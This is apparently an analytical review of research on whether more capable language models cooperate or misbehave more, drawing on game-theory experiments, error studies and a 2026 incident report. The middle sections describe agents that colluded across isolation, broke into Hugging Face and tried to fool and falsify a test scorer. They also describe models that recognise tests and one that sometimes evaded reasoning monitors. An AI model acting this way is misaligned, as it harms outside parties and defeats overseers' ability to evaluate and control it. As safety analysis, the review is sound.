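Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a fund, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Before each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other and a group without this option.

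Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in a similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed more when the researchers raised its reasoning effort. It contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

The figure for the high setting comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance. In that run, the copies earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. They must have lost the difference by punishing each other, since each token spent on punishment took three from its target. More reasoning evidently didn't make o3-mini more selfish, but it also didn't increase the group's earnings.

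### Newer models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated or thought several moves ahead, so models with similar strategic skill cooperated at very different rates.

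Which company made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning did. Cooperation by OpenAI's "mini" models fell from 50% (GPT-4o Mini) to 39% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6% (GPT-5 Mini). Cooperation rose over successive generations of Google's Flash models, from 8% to 29% and then 57%. Both companies' models were becoming more capable, so greater capability can't by itself explain both trends.

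When Affonso tested the same model with and without extended reasoning, its cooperation rate barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it, and the two rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other. The large drops in cooperation that Li and Shirado found therefore don't seem to be a general effect of reasoning.

Model size appears to matter more. Anthropic's larger models cooperated 69 to 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the small Haiku models. But the small models played against various other models, including habitual defectors, while the large ones played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

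The whole difference in cooperation between the large and small models could come from their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If an opponent cooperates in a share q of rounds, a model that responds like this will cooperate in about 0.045 + 0.883q of them. It would cooperate in about 71% of rounds against an opponent that cooperates in 75% of them, and in about 40% against one that cooperates in 40%.

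The last round is more revealing because the models knew the game would end after ten rounds, so nobody could retaliate after the tenth. People usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a shrewd but selfish player would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso thinks Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have worked backwards from the end of the game. Claude could also have been copying its opponent's previous move, as it did throughout the game.

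Other recent studies also find that newer models respond strongly to how their partners behave. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 52% to 57% of the time overall, but 91% with generous partners and 18% with partners who tried to exploit them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions. These results are closer to the reciprocity of the more able truck drivers than to unconditional kindness.

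Cooperation rates can depend as much on the details of the set-up as on the choice of model, so a single rate is a poor summary of how cooperative a model is. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much past play a model could see. In one game, played without explicit reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate rose from 1% to about 91% as the visible history grew longer, then fell back to under 2%. In another game, the same model cooperated at least 94% of the time, whatever the length of the history.

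### Helping when it costs nothing

A model that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may just be trying to win the game. To rule out this explanation, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used a task in which helping others did not disadvantage the helper. Ten copies of a model each held different information and needed information from the others to finish their own assignments. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

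Across eight models, general ability, as measured by user ratings, barely correlated with the number of assignments completed (r = 0.16). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about -0.6 to 0.8. In the most striking comparison, OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%.

Yadav and colleagues separated willingness from competence by automating half of the exchange. In one version, the system made all the requests, and the models only had to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request automatically:

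| Model | Normal task | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Both OpenAI models did well when they no longer had to answer requests, which suggests they could understand and carry out the rest of the task. They did badly when answering was their main job, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models withheld information. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. Models that had shared little also did better when they were given a small bonus for sharing.

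It is less clear that o3-mini was uncooperative, because it answered 95% of the requests it received in the normal task. The automated version generated far more requests, and o3-mini may have handled the volume badly. The table also suggests that o3 and o3-mini were similarly willing to share, so the gap between 17% and 50% is weak evidence that the more capable model was less cooperative.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

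An agent that fails at random is less likely to gain lasting power than one that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They had models attempt the same task many times, then divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. If the target is 0, an agent that scores 4 every time has a squared error of 16, all from bias, while one that alternates between 4 and -4 has the same squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

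One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced that share for most models, perhaps because it gave them more chance to correct mistakes.

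Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but about as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a goal. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

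A model can become less erratic even as random error makes up a larger share of its total error. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance, the random part, falls from 9 to 4, the total error drops from 18 to 5, but the share from variance rises from 50% to 80%. Larger models could therefore make fewer slips, as more intelligent people did in the prisoner's dilemma, while the random share of their error grows.

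Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will more often cause something like an industrial accident than consistently pursue a bad goal. But their main tasks had clear right answers, and they didn't think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that when training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

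In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tests, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

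A design oversight made some of the tests impossible to pass honestly. Many agents given such tests looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

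The agents cooperated extremely well by the standards of a public goods game. They divided up work, shared what they found and sometimes risked failing their own tests to help the others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already active in the group joined the attack. The agents cooperated with one another while harming outsiders, so a high score in a cooperation game is weak evidence that an agent will behave well towards people.

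The intrusion is also the closest thing in this evidence to power-seeking. The agents tried to gain access and control that nobody had given them, although only a test score was at stake. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that some agents joined to obtain shared computing resources or login details. This fits instrumental convergence, and METR's account of the motive gives no sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

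It is harder to tell whether greater ability made the agents more willing to do this. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Without knowing how many agents used each model, we can't tell which was more likely to join. A weaker model might have been just as willing but unable to find the other agents or break in.

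The investigation covered one week, and METR had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. It relied heavily on AI systems to read the records and warns that these systems were often unreliable. It did not examine how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. Greenblatt notes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

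According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported incidents similar to the intrusion, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Such lists can't show how the rate of misconduct varies with ability unless they also record how often models at each level of ability had the same opportunity to misbehave.

### From one generation to the next

OpenAI's own tests show no steady trend from one model to the next. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in programming tasks. But in its alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

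GPT-6 Astra was much more capable, but OpenAI had also seen the Hugging Face intrusion by then and had a strong reason to train against such conduct. The improvement suggests that a developer can reduce misconduct while making a model more capable, but it is weak evidence that the added capability caused the improvement.

### When models recognise a test

These comparisons depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did that it might be in a test. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

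This problem probably gets worse as models improve, because noticing a test takes some of the same skills as doing well in it. Suppose an older model never recognises a test and misbehaves in 10% of them. A newer model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is only 2%, even though it behaves no better than the older model outside tests.

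Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were taking a test, which is why they focused so much on the scorer. They expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, so they tried to falsify the record.

Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write before acting. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade this monitoring, mostly in tests that instructed it to. This shows that the model can hide misconduct, not that it tends to, but it makes a low rate of detected misconduct somewhat less reassuring in a more capable model.

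### Artificial games and borrowed habits

In most economic games, a model reads a few lines of text and earns points that it can't spend. A model that gives away these points might act differently when negotiating a contract for a paying client. Affonso did not test at scale whether a different cover story or a stated goal would change the results. The Hugging Face agents were also taking an artificial test, but they did real harm, so artificial conditions don't guarantee harmless behaviour.

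Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about people playing these games, including textbooks that explain why a rational player should defect. A reasoning model that defects may be repeating the textbook answer, and a model that cooperates may be copying how decent people talk. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but a model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs.

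If models are imitating people, similar results in the two are weak evidence for a general law linking intelligence and good conduct, because the models' results are partly a copy of the human ones. Imitation could still make a real agent behave well. But habits learned from human text can change when a developer changes the later training. Cooperation among OpenAI's mini models fell from 50% to 6%, which suggests that these habits can change a great deal within a few generations.
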